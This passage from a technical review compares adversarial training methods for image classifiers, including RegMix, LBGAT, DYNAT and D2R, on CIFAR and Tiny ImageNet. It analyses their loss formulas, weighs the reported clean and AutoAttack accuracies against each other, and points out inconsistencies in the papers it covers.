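| Random | 73.81 / 37.07 | 84.41 / 46.80 |
| From the previous batch | 86.51 / 43.30 | 83.15 / 47.47 |
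| From the previous epoch | 85.97 / 43.39 | 82.75 / 47.94 |
| From all previous epochs | 86.33 / 43.99 | 81.72 / 49.00 |

With a random start and no penalty, robust accuracy fell to zero by the last epoch, and the penalty alone prevented this. In the other three rows, the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy by 4.2 to 5.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points. Penalizing disagreement between two outputs can therefore lower clean accuracy even when both come from perturbed images.

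*Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces FGSM-PGK, which keeps the same penalty and makes two changes. It gives a gradient more weight in the running sum when the current adversarial examples fool the network more often. It also averages the network's weights over training. Ordinary averaging did not stop one-step training with random starts from collapsing, because the average included the collapsed weights. FGSM-PGK therefore gives the current weights less influence in the average when the network classifies too many of its adversarial training examples correctly.

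In the newer method, the penalty still contributes more to robustness than weight averaging does. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the full version had 81.58% clean accuracy and 49.51% accuracy under AutoAttack. Removing the penalty changed these to 84.07% and 46.08%, while removing weight averaging changed them to 81.77% and 49.02%.

### The two RegMix losses

Liu and Ojha object that a squared distance treats the two outputs as equally important. Their first loss, adversarial mutual regularization (AMR), replaces the distance with KL divergences in both directions and weights them unequally. Their second, adversarial generalization regularization (AGR), adds a term for the clean output. With q for the probabilities on x′, r for those on the starting perturbation and p for those on the clean image, the printed formulas are

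$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AMR}}=\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AGR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AMR}}+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The α term is the main one and is meant to draw q towards r. Liu and Ojha added the clean target because r often favours the wrong class.

The RegMix experiments set α, β and γ to 50, 20 and 20 on CIFAR-10, and to 1200, 700 and 700 on CIFAR-100. These weights are much larger than the usual 6 in TRADES, but part of the difference may come from how the software averages the loss. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, the default setting doesn't return the true KL divergence. It averages over classes as well as images, which divides the result by the number of classes. If RegMix uses the default, its weights are equivalent to 5, 2 and 2 on CIFAR-10 and 12, 7 and 7 on CIFAR-100.

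The direction of the divergences is uncertain too. Liu and Ojha describe r as the target in KL(q‖r), so the formulas may follow PyTorch's argument order, which puts the prediction first. In that case the clean term is really KL(p‖q), the same divergence that TRADES uses.

The direction of the divergence may not matter much. In the earlier three-class example, it is 0.37 one way and 0.41 the other. The gap becomes large only when one distribution gives almost no probability to a class that the other favours.

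The word "target" is also imprecise here, because gradients pass through all three outputs. Each loss term therefore moves both of the outputs it compares, as in TRADES.

Liu and Ojha are also unclear about the starting perturbation, which they call "prior-guided" in some passages and random in others. Random noise usually changes a network's prediction much less than an attack does, so if the start is random, r is close to the clean prediction and AGR mostly reinforces what AMR already does. If the start comes from earlier attacks, as in FGSM-PGK, the clean output is a target more distinct from r.

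### Results with and without the clean target

AGR and AMR differ only in the γ term, so subtracting one result from the other gives the best available estimate of what the clean target did. The table lists clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD-10 and accuracy under AutoAttack, in that order, at the best checkpoint and with perturbations of 8/255:

| Setting | AMR (%) | AGR (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
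| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.43 / 56.88 / 49.73 | 80.08 / 57.46 / 49.86 | −1.35 / +0.58 / +0.13 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.08 / 33.26 / 27.27 | 53.57 / 33.29 / 27.42 | −2.51 / +0.03 / +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.43 / 61.28 / 52.79 | 83.43 / 61.10 / 53.04 | −1.00 / −0.18 / +0.25 |

Each test set has 10,000 images. With the clean target added, the models in the three settings classified 13, 15 and 25 more images correctly under AutoAttack, but 135, 251 and 100 fewer unperturbed images. When Pan and Yao trained FGSM-PGI three times on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.08 points under AutoAttack and 0.63 points on clean images. A robust gain of 0.13 points could therefore easily be chance. The clean losses are larger and occur in all three settings.

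For the WideResNet, whether AGR was more robust than AMR depended on the attack. AGR was 0.18 points worse under PGD-10, 0.34 points better under PGD-50 (the fifty-step version), and 0.19 points worse under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation by optimisation.

Liu and Ojha instead emphasise AGR's gain over FGSM-PGK, which was 1.38 points under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. AMR, which replaces squared distance with KL but has no clean target, achieved 0.80 points of that gain and lost only 0.15 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, AMR gained 0.41 points over FGSM-PGK under AutoAttack and lost 0.19 points of clean accuracy. Adding the clean target gained another 0.15 points under AutoAttack but lost another 2.51 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the switch to KL therefore accounts for most of the gain under AutoAttack, while the clean target accounts for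 nearly all of the drop in clean accuracy.

The FGSM-PGK results for ResNet-18 also match those of Jia and colleagues to the last decimal, so Liu and Ojha probably copied them from the earlier paper. If so, differences in hardware or code could contribute to the gap between FGSM-PGK and RegMix. The AMR and AGR results, at least, come from the same group and code.

The clean target doesn't seem to have helped by slowing robust overfitting, which is how Wu and colleagues' averaged copy appeared to help. AMR had little overfitting to slow, since its AutoAttack accuracy at the last checkpoint was within 0.06 points of its accuracy at the best checkpoint in all three settings. AGR's advantage at the last checkpoint was 0.11 to 0.20 points, about the same as at the best checkpoint.

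### Larger perturbations and Tiny ImageNet

Liu and Ojha also tested the WideResNet with perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual bound. These are the best-checkpoint results, in per cent:

| Attack at 16/255 | FGSM-PGK | AMR | AGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 48.17 | 48.23 | 49.42 |
| PGD-50 | 43.80 | 43.55 | 44.71 |
| AutoAttack | 34.81 | 33.70 | 34.59 |

The clean target helped more at this perturbation size than at 8/255, adding 1.19 points under PGD-10 and 0.89 under AutoAttack. FGSM-PGK, which has no clean target, still had the highest AutoAttack accuracy. AMR scored 1.11 points lower, and adding the clean target to it closed most of that gap. PGD-10 is a poor measure of robustness at this size, since forty more steps lowered every model's accuracy by more than four points.

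At the last checkpoint, FGSM-PGK scored 26.67% under AutoAttack, much lower than AGR's 34.32%. The same run also fell at 8/255, from 52.36% at its best checkpoint to 40.25% at its last. Jia and colleagues had reported a best result of 53.28% for FGSM-PGK on this architecture, which is higher than both the rerun and AGR's 53.04%. AGR therefore beats FGSM-PGK on the WideResNet at 8/255 only when compared with the rerun.

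The experiments on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, add little evidence. AGR had 26.42% clean accuracy, 13.79% under PGD-10 and 9.31% under AutoAttack, compared with 26.79%, 13.66% and 9.20% for FGSM-PGK. There is no AMR result, so the results don't separate the effect of the clean target from that of the KL terms. Liu and Ojha also shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, which may be why both methods scored so low. Jia and colleagues had reached 18.33% under AutoAttack with FGSM-PGK on the dataset's 64-by-64 images, using a slightly different network.

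Several details in the RegMix paper don't agree with each other:

- The CIFAR-100 table has no row for AMR but has one for "FGSM-SAR", a name that the paper never defines. It is almost certainly AMR, because the accompanying discussion names AMR, and a figure caption describes FGSM-SAR as the version without the generalization term.
- The discussion of the WideResNet results quotes 57.46% under PGD-10, which the tables list for ResNet-18. The discussion of ResNet-18 quotes 49.42% at 16/255, which they list for the WideResNet.
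- Liu and Ojha mention 95 training epochs in one place and 98 in another, but also state that they kept the baseline's number of epochs, which was 110.
- For FGSM-PGK on the WideResNet, the Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack results are both 52.36%. For AMR and AGR, the same two attacks differ by about three points, so one of the FGSM-PGK figures may be a copying error.

The first discrepancy matters only if FGSM-SAR is not AMR. The uncertainty about epochs would matter more if AMR and AGR trained for different lengths of time, because clean accuracy can change late in training.

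### Why clean accuracy may have fallen

Liu and Ojha don't explain why adding clean knowledge lowered clean accuracy. The explanations below are inferences from the loss and from related experiments.

The γ term may pull the clean prediction towards the adversarial one. TRADES has the same problem, but its loss also compares the clean prediction with the true label, which counteracts the pull. FGSM-PGK applies its label term only to the adversarial image. If RegMix keeps that term unchanged, no part of its loss compares the clean prediction with the true label.

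In the three-class example, the KL gradient on the correct class's clean score is 0.33 in the TRADES direction and 0.40 in the other. An effective γ of 2 doubles these to 0.66 and 0.80, and a descent step lowers the score in both cases. In AGR, the correct label can affect the clean output only indirectly, through the weights shared by clean and adversarial images, so the network can reduce the loss by becoming less certain about clean images.

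The clean target may raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy because it increases the total weight of the KL terms, rather than because it uses clean predictions. AGR keeps α and β and adds γ, which raises the total from 70 to 90 on CIFAR-10 and from 1,900 to 2,600 on CIFAR-100. The FGSM-PGI results already showed that stronger agreement between two perturbed outputs can have the same effect.

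The size of the trade-off on CIFAR-10 fits this second explanation. With ResNet-18, AGR scored 0.56 points higher than AMR under PGD-20 but 1.35 points lower in clean accuracy. Raising the weight in TRADES from 4 to 5 had a similar effect. The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-100, where AGR gained only 0.09 points under PGD-20 and lost 2.51 points of clean accuracy.

Liu and Ojha do not report a version with a stop-gradient on the clean output, which could have separated the two explanations. If clean accuracy recovered in that version, the movement of the clean prediction would be the likely cause of the drop. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because Waseda and colleagues found that a stop-gradient did little for clean accuracy unless clean and adversarial images also had separate normalisation layers. A simpler control would be to train AMR with an extra weight of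 20 on its existing terms, which would show how much of the change comes from stronger agreement alone.

Liu and Ojha also state that raising γ improves generalisation and robustness, but they give results for only one nonzero value per dataset. Jia and colleagues swept the weight λ of the FGSM-PGI penalty in their *Supplementary Material for "Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training"*. They tried values from 6 to 15 and found the highest robust accuracy at 10, but they did not plot clean accuracy, so the sweep doesn't show the trade-off between the two. Liu and Ojha also don't report repeated runs with different seeds, which would be needed to judge the small AutoAttack differences.

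GAT, an older fast method, provides a rough check on whether a clean target must lower clean accuracy. It penalises the squared distance between the adversarial and clean outputs, so it uses a clean target where FGSM-PGI uses a perturbed one. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on CIFAR-10, GAT had much higher clean accuracy than FGSM-PGI (85.10% versus 79.72%) and slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack (49.15% versus 49.89%).

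This comparison is weak evidence, though. GAT also makes its adversarial examples differently, and Jia and colleagues had found the opposite ranking for clean accuracy, with GAT at 79.79% and FGSM-PGI at 81.72%. Pan and Yao trained every method with averaged weights and softened labels, which may have changed the order.

### Forcing the target to be correct

A clean prediction can still be wrong, and one remedy is to correct it before using it as a target. DGAD, a 2024 distillation method by Park and Min, does this by rearranging a teacher's probabilities so that the correct class has the largest one. When Liu and Ojha adjusted the clean or adversarial distributions in RegMix to agree with the true label, robust accuracy fell. They suspect that fixed corrections make the model overconfident.

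They give no numbers for this experiment and don't specify how they changed the distributions. If they swapped two probabilities, as DGAD does, the corrected target would be exactly as confident as the original, so the overconfidence would have to come from something else. Wu and colleagues' method also keeps the correct class on top, and the full method raised AutoAttack accuracy, but its targets start out softer and don't change in response to the loss.

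## Learning the target: a clean network trained alongside the robust one

TRADES and RegMix can reduce their losses by making the robust model's clean prediction worse. If a separate network makes the clean prediction, this damage affects a network that isn't used after training. Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (LBGAT; Cui et al., 2021) uses a small guide model for this purpose. The guide learns to classify clean images, and the robust model learns to match the guide's logits for those images when it receives the adversarial versions.

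### How LBGAT works

Each training step has four parts:

1. PGD attacks the robust model and turns every clean image x in the batch into an adversarial example x′.
2. The guide model computes logits g for x, and the robust model computes logits z′ for x′.
3. The loss compares the guide's prediction with the true label, and compares g with z′.
4. Gradient descent updates both networks.

With K classes, the loss for one image is

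$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LBGAT}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(z'_i-g_i)^2+\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\mathrm{softmax}(g)\big)$$

Cui and colleagues left a label term out of the robust model's loss so that the model would match the guide's decision boundary as closely as possible.

In the main experiments, the guide is a ResNet-18 and the robust model is a WideResNet-34-10. The guide adds little computation to training because it requires only one forward and one backward pass per batch, while the attack takes ten of each through the much larger robust model.

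There is no stop-gradient on g, so the squared error also changes the guide. The gradient on the guide's logits is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial g_i}=\frac{2}{K}(g_i-z'_i)+(p_i-y_i)$$

where p is the guide's probability distribution and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient is zero when gᵢ − z′ᵢ = (K/2)(yᵢ − pᵢ). With ten classes and a guide that gives the correct class a probability of 90%, the guide's logit for that class is then only 0.5 above the robust model's. A network trained on labels alone has no such limit, because it can keep lowering its loss by raising the correct logit. The squared error thus keeps the guide from becoming far more confident than the robust model can be under attack. With a hundred classes the corresponding gap is 5, so the restraint is weaker.

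Cui and colleagues explain the effect on clean accuracy by how the attack works. PGD searches for the point x′ near x with the highest loss, so a model trained to classify x′ correctly should also classify x correctly. This explains why a model trained on adversarial examples can classify clean images at all, but not why the guide's logits work better than labels, since the same reasoning applies to plain adversarial training, which has lower clean accuracy.

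One proposed explanation for the gain in robustness is that the clean network's logits contain information about which classes resemble each other, which a hard label lacks. A clean-trained network may confuse a dog with a cat, which looks similar, whereas an attack can push an adversarially trained network towards any class, such as a truck.

### Results against TRADES

Cui and colleagues also combined LBGAT with TRADES. They replaced the label term of TRADES with the LBGAT loss and kept the KL term, which compares the robust model's outputs on x and x′. Setting the weight of that term to zero leaves only the LBGAT loss. The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent, for WideResNet-34-10:

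| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64 / 48.11 | 62.37 / 22.24 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92 / 52.64 | 56.50 / 26.87 |
| LBGAT, TRADES term at weight 0 | 88.22 / 52.86 | 70.03 / 27.05 |
| LBGAT, TRADES term at weight 6 | 81.98 / 53.14 | 60.43 / 29.34 |

LBGAT without the TRADES term improved on TRADES at weight 6 almost entirely in clean accuracy, which was 3.3 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack accuracy rose by only about 0.2 points on each dataset. The robust gains looked larger when measured with PGD-20, at 0.9 and 2.1 points.

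On CIFAR-10, LBGAT's clean accuracy was close to that of TRADES at weight 1, but its robust accuracy was 4.8 points higher. On CIFAR-100, LBGAT had higher clean and robust accuracy. The guide model therefore did more than move the robust model to another point on the TRADES trade-off.

Restoring the TRADES term at weight 6 lowered clean accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.6 on CIFAR-100, and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 and 2.3 points, respectively. Both versions of LBGAT use a clean target from the guide, so these changes come from adding agreement with the robust model's own clean output.

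The training attack also appears to matter. At weight 0 the combined loss is identical to the original LBGAT loss, but Cui and colleagues list different results for the two:

| Dataset | Original LBGAT, clean / PGD-20 (%) | TRADES term at weight 0, clean / PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.08 / 56.60 | 88.22 / 57.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.29 / 34.30 | 70.03 / 33.01 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.50 / 14.00 | 47.80 / 14.31 |

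The paper doesn't explain the difference. The most likely cause is that the combined version kept the TRADES attack, which doesn't use the label. If so, the attack accounts for 11 points of clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. The comparison with TRADES would still be fair, because both methods would use the same attack. But comparing LBGAT's 88.22% with the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training would attribute some of the attack's effect to the guide.

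Cui and colleagues also report that LBGAT better resists transferred attacks, in which the attacker makes the perturbations on a different network. On CIFAR-100, LBGAT had 68.35% accuracy and TRADES had 55.52% against perturbations made on a clean-trained network. These figures are 1.7 and 1.0 points below the models' respective clean accuracies, so the 12.8-point gap mostly reflects the difference in clean accuracy.

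Later work confirms the gain in clean accuracy on the CIFAR datasets. Waseda and colleagues trained LBGAT five times on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and averaged 88.19% clean accuracy and 52.56% accuracy under AutoAttack. The standard deviation of the AutoAttack accuracy was 0.34 points, larger than the 0.22 points by which the original LBGAT beat TRADES. With ResNet-18 as the robust model, LBGAT's average clean accuracy was 3.8 points above that of TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 points above it on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack accuracy differed by less than half a point on both datasets.

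LBGAT did worse on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes with larger images. In Waseda and colleagues' test, it reached 80.80% clean and 50.42% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 84.58% and 52.25% for plain adversarial training. They had to lower LBGAT's learning rate because its gradients exploded, which may have contributed to the worse result. Squared error is prone to exploding gradients because its gradient grows with the gap between the two networks' logits, while the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each logit never exceeds 1 in size.

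Plain adversarial training has also become a stronger baseline. *ExGrad* (2026) lists 85.74 ± 0.71% clean and 51.84 ± 0.33% AutoAttack accuracy for this baseline on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10. LBGAT's original figures are 2.5 points higher for clean accuracy and 1.0 point higher for AutoAttack, though Cui and colleagues used a perturbation of 0.031, slightly smaller than 8/255.

On CIFAR-100, RobustBench now ranks LBGAT without the TRADES term 34th of 38 models. The leading model has 75.22% accuracy on clean inputs and 42.67% under AutoAttack, but it is a larger network trained with 50 million extra synthetic images.

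### Labels, squared error and shared weights

Cui and colleagues tested two changes to the loss on CIFAR-10, using the version with the TRADES term at weight 0:

| Loss for the robust model | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the guide's logits | 88.22 | 57.55 |
| The same, plus cross-entropy with the true label | 88.35 | 55.50 |
| KL divergence from the guide instead of squared error | 88.00 | 56.10 |

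Adding the true label to the training loss lowered robust accuracy by 2.05 points and hardly changed clean accuracy. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the robust model should learn from the guide alone. The label term pushes the correct class's logits ever higher, while the squared error pulls them toward the guide's more moderate values, so the two terms can conflict even when the guide is right.

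It is harder to explain why squared error works better than KL. One possible reason follows from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, a later analysis with the same first author, which splits KL divergence into parts, one of them a squared error. If the guide's output comes first in the divergence, that part trains only the guide. Matching logits directly trains the robust model on squared error too.

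The later paper tests how much this matters in adversarial training, but in a single network built on TRADES. Letting the squared-error part train the adversarial output as well raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 30.20% to 30.42% and clean accuracy from 62.54% to 62.69%. These gains are much smaller than the 1.45-point difference between squared error and KL in LBGAT. Also weighting the squared error by average predictions for each class, instead of by the prediction for each image, helped more, raising clean accuracy to 65.76% and AutoAttack accuracy to 31.91%. The resulting model is more robust than any of the LBGAT models above and has no guide model, but the method also perturbs the network's weights during training and gradually enlarges the attack.

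Cui and colleagues also tested whether the guide has to be a separate network by making the two models share their convolution weights while each kept its own batch normalisation. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 70.03% to 64.89% and AutoAttack accuracy from 27.05% to 24.02%. With the TRADES term at weight 6, clean accuracy stayed about the same and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

AR-AT (Waseda et al.) works well with shared weights, but it uses both separate normalisation and a stop-gradient. The shared-weight version of LBGAT used separate normalisation but apparently no stop-gradient, so gradients from the disagreement could still reach the shared weights through the clean output. This fits the drop in clean accuracy.

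Using a separate clean network as the guide also gives the robust model more freedom to represent clean and adversarial images differently. Waseda and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.9236 between LBGAT's representations of a clean image and its adversarial version, lower than for TRADES or plain adversarial training.

### Does the guide have to keep learning?

LBGAT grew out of a simpler method, Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (BGAT), which trains the clean network first and then freezes it. Cui and colleagues compared the two methods on their own, with the TRADES term at weight 0, and with logit pairing. The table gives clean accuracy followed by PGD-20 accuracy, in per cent:

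| Variant | CIFAR-10, frozen | CIFAR-10, learning | CIFAR-100, frozen | CIFAR-100, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 89.00 / 55.40 | 87.08 / 56.60 | 67.72 / 30.20 | 66.29 / 34.30 |
| TRADES term at weight 0 | 89.06 / 56.75 | 88.22 / 57.55 | 71.27 / 28.70 | 70.03 / 33.01 |
| With logit pairing | 86.58 / 55.74 | 85.05 / 57.60 | 63.46 / 31.27 | 62.67 / 35.25 |

In all six comparisons, the learning guide gave higher robust accuracy than the frozen teacher but lower clean accuracy. The robust gain was about 4 points on CIFAR-100 and between 0.8 and 1.9 points on CIFAR-10.

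However, the teachers also differ in architecture, which could affect accuracy independently of freezing. BGAT's frozen teacher is an ensemble of a WideResNet and an InceptionResNetV2, while LBGAT's teacher is a single ResNet-18. The ensemble is larger and probably more accurate on clean images, which could explain BGAT's higher clean accuracy. Its logits may also be harder for a robust model to reproduce, which could explain BGAT's lower robust accuracy.

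In *D2R*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 for both the learning guide and the frozen one. The robust model had higher PGD-20 accuracy with the learning guide, so size and architecture can't account for that guide's whole advantage. The paper plots only robustness for this test, so we can't tell whether the frozen guide kept its advantage in clean accuracy. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) also suggests that a fixed clean target can be too demanding. There, directly using a frozen clean-trained teacher lowered both the clean and robust accuracy of a ResNet-18.

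Even when the architectures match, a learning guide differs from a frozen one because its predictions start weak and improve along with the robust model, and because the squared error also trains it to match the robust model. A stop-gradient on the guide's logits would remove the second difference but keep the first. None of these papers reports that experiment with the full logits.

### Passing on only the top class

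Liu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Label Adversarial Training for Deep Learning Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the guide's logits with a hard label. Their method, DYNAT, takes the guide's most probable class on the clean image, ŷ, and trains the robust model to predict that class on the adversarial example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DYNAT}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\mathrm{softmax}(g)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{y},f(x')\big),\qquad \hat{y}=\arg\max_i g_i$$

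They expected labels that start out unreliable and improve during training to reduce robust overfitting. These are their results for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, again with a ResNet-18 as the guide:

| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.17 | 55.08 | 51.69 |
| LBGAT | 88.22 | 54.66 | 52.20 |
| DYNAT | 89.16 | 51.78 | 49.20 |

DYNAT's clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher than LBGAT's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.0 points lower. It was also less robust than plain adversarial training. Liu, Duan and colleagues report that repeated runs gave identical results, which they say rules out randomness. Runs with the same random seed should give identical results, so this doesn't show how much the accuracy would vary with another seed. But the drop under AutoAttack is about nine times the standard deviation that Waseda and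 colleagues found for LBGAT, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 3-point gain in robustness may not come from the guide's full logits alone, because DYNAT changes three things at once. It discards the guide's scores for every class except the top one. It also cuts the feedback from the robust model to the guide, since a small change in the logits almost never changes the top class and the gradient through ŷ is therefore zero. And it replaces squared error with cross-entropy.

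When Cui and colleagues switched the loss to KL divergence but kept the soft probabilities, accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 1.45 points, about half of DYNAT's 2.88-point drop. This gives only a rough idea of how much the change of loss matters, because the two groups' measurements differ. For LBGAT with the same 88.22% clean accuracy, Cui and colleagues reported 57.55% under PGD-20, while Liu, Duan and colleagues reported 54.66%. A fairer test would use the same cross-entropy loss and a stop-gradient in both cases, and change only whether the robust model's target is the guide's full distribution or its top class.

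DYNAT's difference from plain adversarial training is also puzzling. The top class of a guide trained on labels will eventually match the true label for nearly all its training images, so the two methods should use almost the same targets late in training. Yet DYNAT's clean accuracy was 4.0 points higher and its AutoAttack accuracy was 2.5 points lower. The guide's unreliable labels early in training may explain some of this, but so may a different training attack or a later checkpoint. LBGAT's clean accuracy also appeared to depend on the attack.

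In another experiment, Liu, Duan and colleagues did vary the attack. They combined DYNAT with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which adds worst-case changes to the network's weights during training, and with a TRADES term at weight 1. This version had 88.41% clean and 54.10% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they changed the attack to maximise the cross-entropy with the guide's top class, clean accuracy fell to 86.21% and AutoAttack accuracy rose to 55.30%. AWP without DYNAT had 85.57% and 53.90%, so a network trained on a guide's hard labels can be strongly robust when other techniques provide the robustness.

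The large gain that hard labels appear to give on CIFAR-100, where DYNAT has 67.25% clean accuracy and LBGAT has 60.64%, depends on which version of LBGAT is used. The 60.64% is the score that Cui and colleagues list for their released model with the TRADES term at weight 6. Their released model without that term has 70.25%, three points more than DYNAT. The CIFAR-10 comparison uses the version without the term, which has 88.22%, so the baseline differs between the two datasets.

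Methods that include AWP allow a somewhat fairer comparison on CIFAR-100. DYNAT with AWP, the TRADES term and the modified attack had 58.87% clean accuracy and about 29.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Cui and colleagues list 62.31% and 30.44% for LBGAT with AWP. LBGAT, which uses the clean network's logits as the target, did better on both measures, although the two groups' training settings may differ.

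One result points slightly the other way. Liu, Duan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with MAIL, a method that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. Adding DYNAT's labels gave 83.71% clean and 49.00% AutoAttack accuracy. Their table also has a row called "MAIL (MSE)", with 82.99% and 48.90%. They don't define the name, but it may mean MAIL combined with LBGAT's squared error. If it does, hard labels were no worse than logits in that setting. Overall, the results favour full logits for robustness, but they don't isolate the value of the guide's scores for the other classes.

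### Adding KL terms and a joint attack

D2R keeps LBGAT's squared error and adds two KL-based terms. If p_g and p_f are the probability distributions of the guide and the robust model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D2R}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LBGAT}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_g(x)\,\|\,p_f(x')\big)+\gamma\,\Big|\mathrm{KL}\big(p_f(x)\,\|\,p_g(x)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_g(x)\,\|\,p_f(x)\big)\Big|$$

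on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the guide's label term has a weight of only 0.1. The α term strengthens the pull between the guide's clean output and the robust model's adversarial output. The γ term compares the two networks on the clean image.

The γ term is an odd measure of agreement because it takes the difference between the two directions of KL divergence. Suppose the guide gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the robust model gives them (0.1, 0.9). The networks favour opposite classes and each divergence is about 1.76, but their difference is zero. The term penalises asymmetry between the divergences and can leave a large disagreement unpenalised. Liu, Liang and colleagues also write that the term's sign determines which network it trains, but in the printed formula gradients reach both networks whatever the sign.

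The attack also uses the guide, maximising KL(p_f(x′)‖p_g(x)), the divergence between the robust model's output on x′ and the guide's output on the clean image x. Liu, Liang and colleagues describe both networks as creating the perturbation, but p_g(x) doesn't depend on x′, so the gradients used to update x′ pass only through the robust model. The attack therefore resembles the TRADES attack, with the guide's clean prediction in place of the robust model's.

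The full version of D2R had 85.68% clean and 54.65% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10. Liu, Liang and colleagues list 88.22% and 52.23% for LBGAT, so D2R's robust accuracy was 2.4 points higher and its clean accuracy 2.5 points lower. In their text, they give the robust gain as 1.81 points, which matches the version without the joint attack.

Their ablation on CIFAR-10 shows where the changes came from:

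| α | γ | Joint attack | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No | 88.35 | 52.80 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 88.14 | 51.69 |
| 20 | 1 | No | 86.48 | 53.52 |
| 30 | 1 | No | 85.87 | 53.87 |
| 30 | 20 | No | 86.00 | 54.04 |
| 30 | 20 | Yes | 85.68 | 54.65 |

In experiments by Liu, Liang and colleagues with γ fixed at 1, raising α from 0 to 30 lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.1 points, which contradicts their statement that both clean and robust accuracy increase with α. Raising γ from 1 to 20 changed both by less than 0.2 points, which could easily be noise. The joint attack added 0.6 points of robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points.

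The fall in clean accuracy shows that a separate guide doesn't remove the trade-off. The cause may be that the robust model has to fit its outputs under attack more closely as α grows. Another possible cause is that a KL term with a weight of 30 pulls the guide's clean prediction towards the robust model's adversarial one, giving the robust model a worse target, but Liu, Liang and colleagues report that the guide's clean accuracy improved when they combined KL with squared error.

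Using the clean network's output as the target still loses less clean accuracy per point of robustness gained than using the robust model's own clean output. On CIFAR-10, adding the TRADES term to LBGAT lowered clean accuracy by 6.2 points and raised robustness by 0.3, while D2R's α term lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robustness by 1.1. D2R also outperformed LBGAT with the TRADES term, by 3.7 points in clean accuracy and 1.5 points under AutoAttack.

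On CIFAR-100, D2R had 61.72% clean and 29.61% AutoAttack accuracy, slightly above the 60.64% and 29.33% that Liu, Liang and colleagues list for LBGAT. That baseline includes the TRADES term, as in the DYNAT comparison. Compared with the released LBGAT model trained without that term, D2R's AutoAttack accuracy was 2.5 points higher, but its clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower.

D2R's clearest gain over LBGAT came on Tiny ImageNet, where Liu, Liang and colleagues trained models with both methods using the same architecture, settings and number of epochs. D2R raised clean accuracy from 49.11% to 49.47% and AutoAttack accuracy from 18.32% to 19.51%.

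## Fixed teachers: clean-trained, robust, or both

A frozen teacher can't adapt to the robust model as a guide model does when the two train together, so its value depends on what it learned beforehand. Researchers disagree about whether to train the teacher on clean or adversarial images. The papers on three distillation methods, ARD, RSLAD and IAD, use robust teachers and treat clean-trained ones as harmful. The LTD paper and several later ones use clean-trained teachers and report higher robust accuracy.

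### What each method copies

Zhou and Pei's *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* reduces each method to the pairs of outputs it compares. In the table, A ← B means that training pulls output A towards B. T is the frozen teacher, f is the robust model, and a superscript τ marks an output softened by a temperature.

| Method | Teacher | Training targets |
|---|---|---|
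| ARD (adversarially robust distillation) | Robust | $f(x)\leftarrow y$; $f^{\tau}(x')\leftarrow T^{\tau}(x)$ |
| RSLAD (Zi and colleagues) | Robust | $f(x)\leftarrow T(x)$; $f(x')\leftarrow T(x)$ |
| IAD (introspective adversarial distillation) | Robust | $f^{\tau}(x')\leftarrow T^{\tau}(x)$; $f^{\tau}(x')\leftarrow f^{\tau}(x)$ |
| LTD (low temperature distillation) | Clean | $f(x)\leftarrow T^{\tau}(x)$; $f(x')\leftarrow f(x)$ |
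| CKTAT (Zhou and Pei) | Clean | $f(x')\leftarrow T^{\tau}(x)$; $f(x')\leftarrow f(x)$ |

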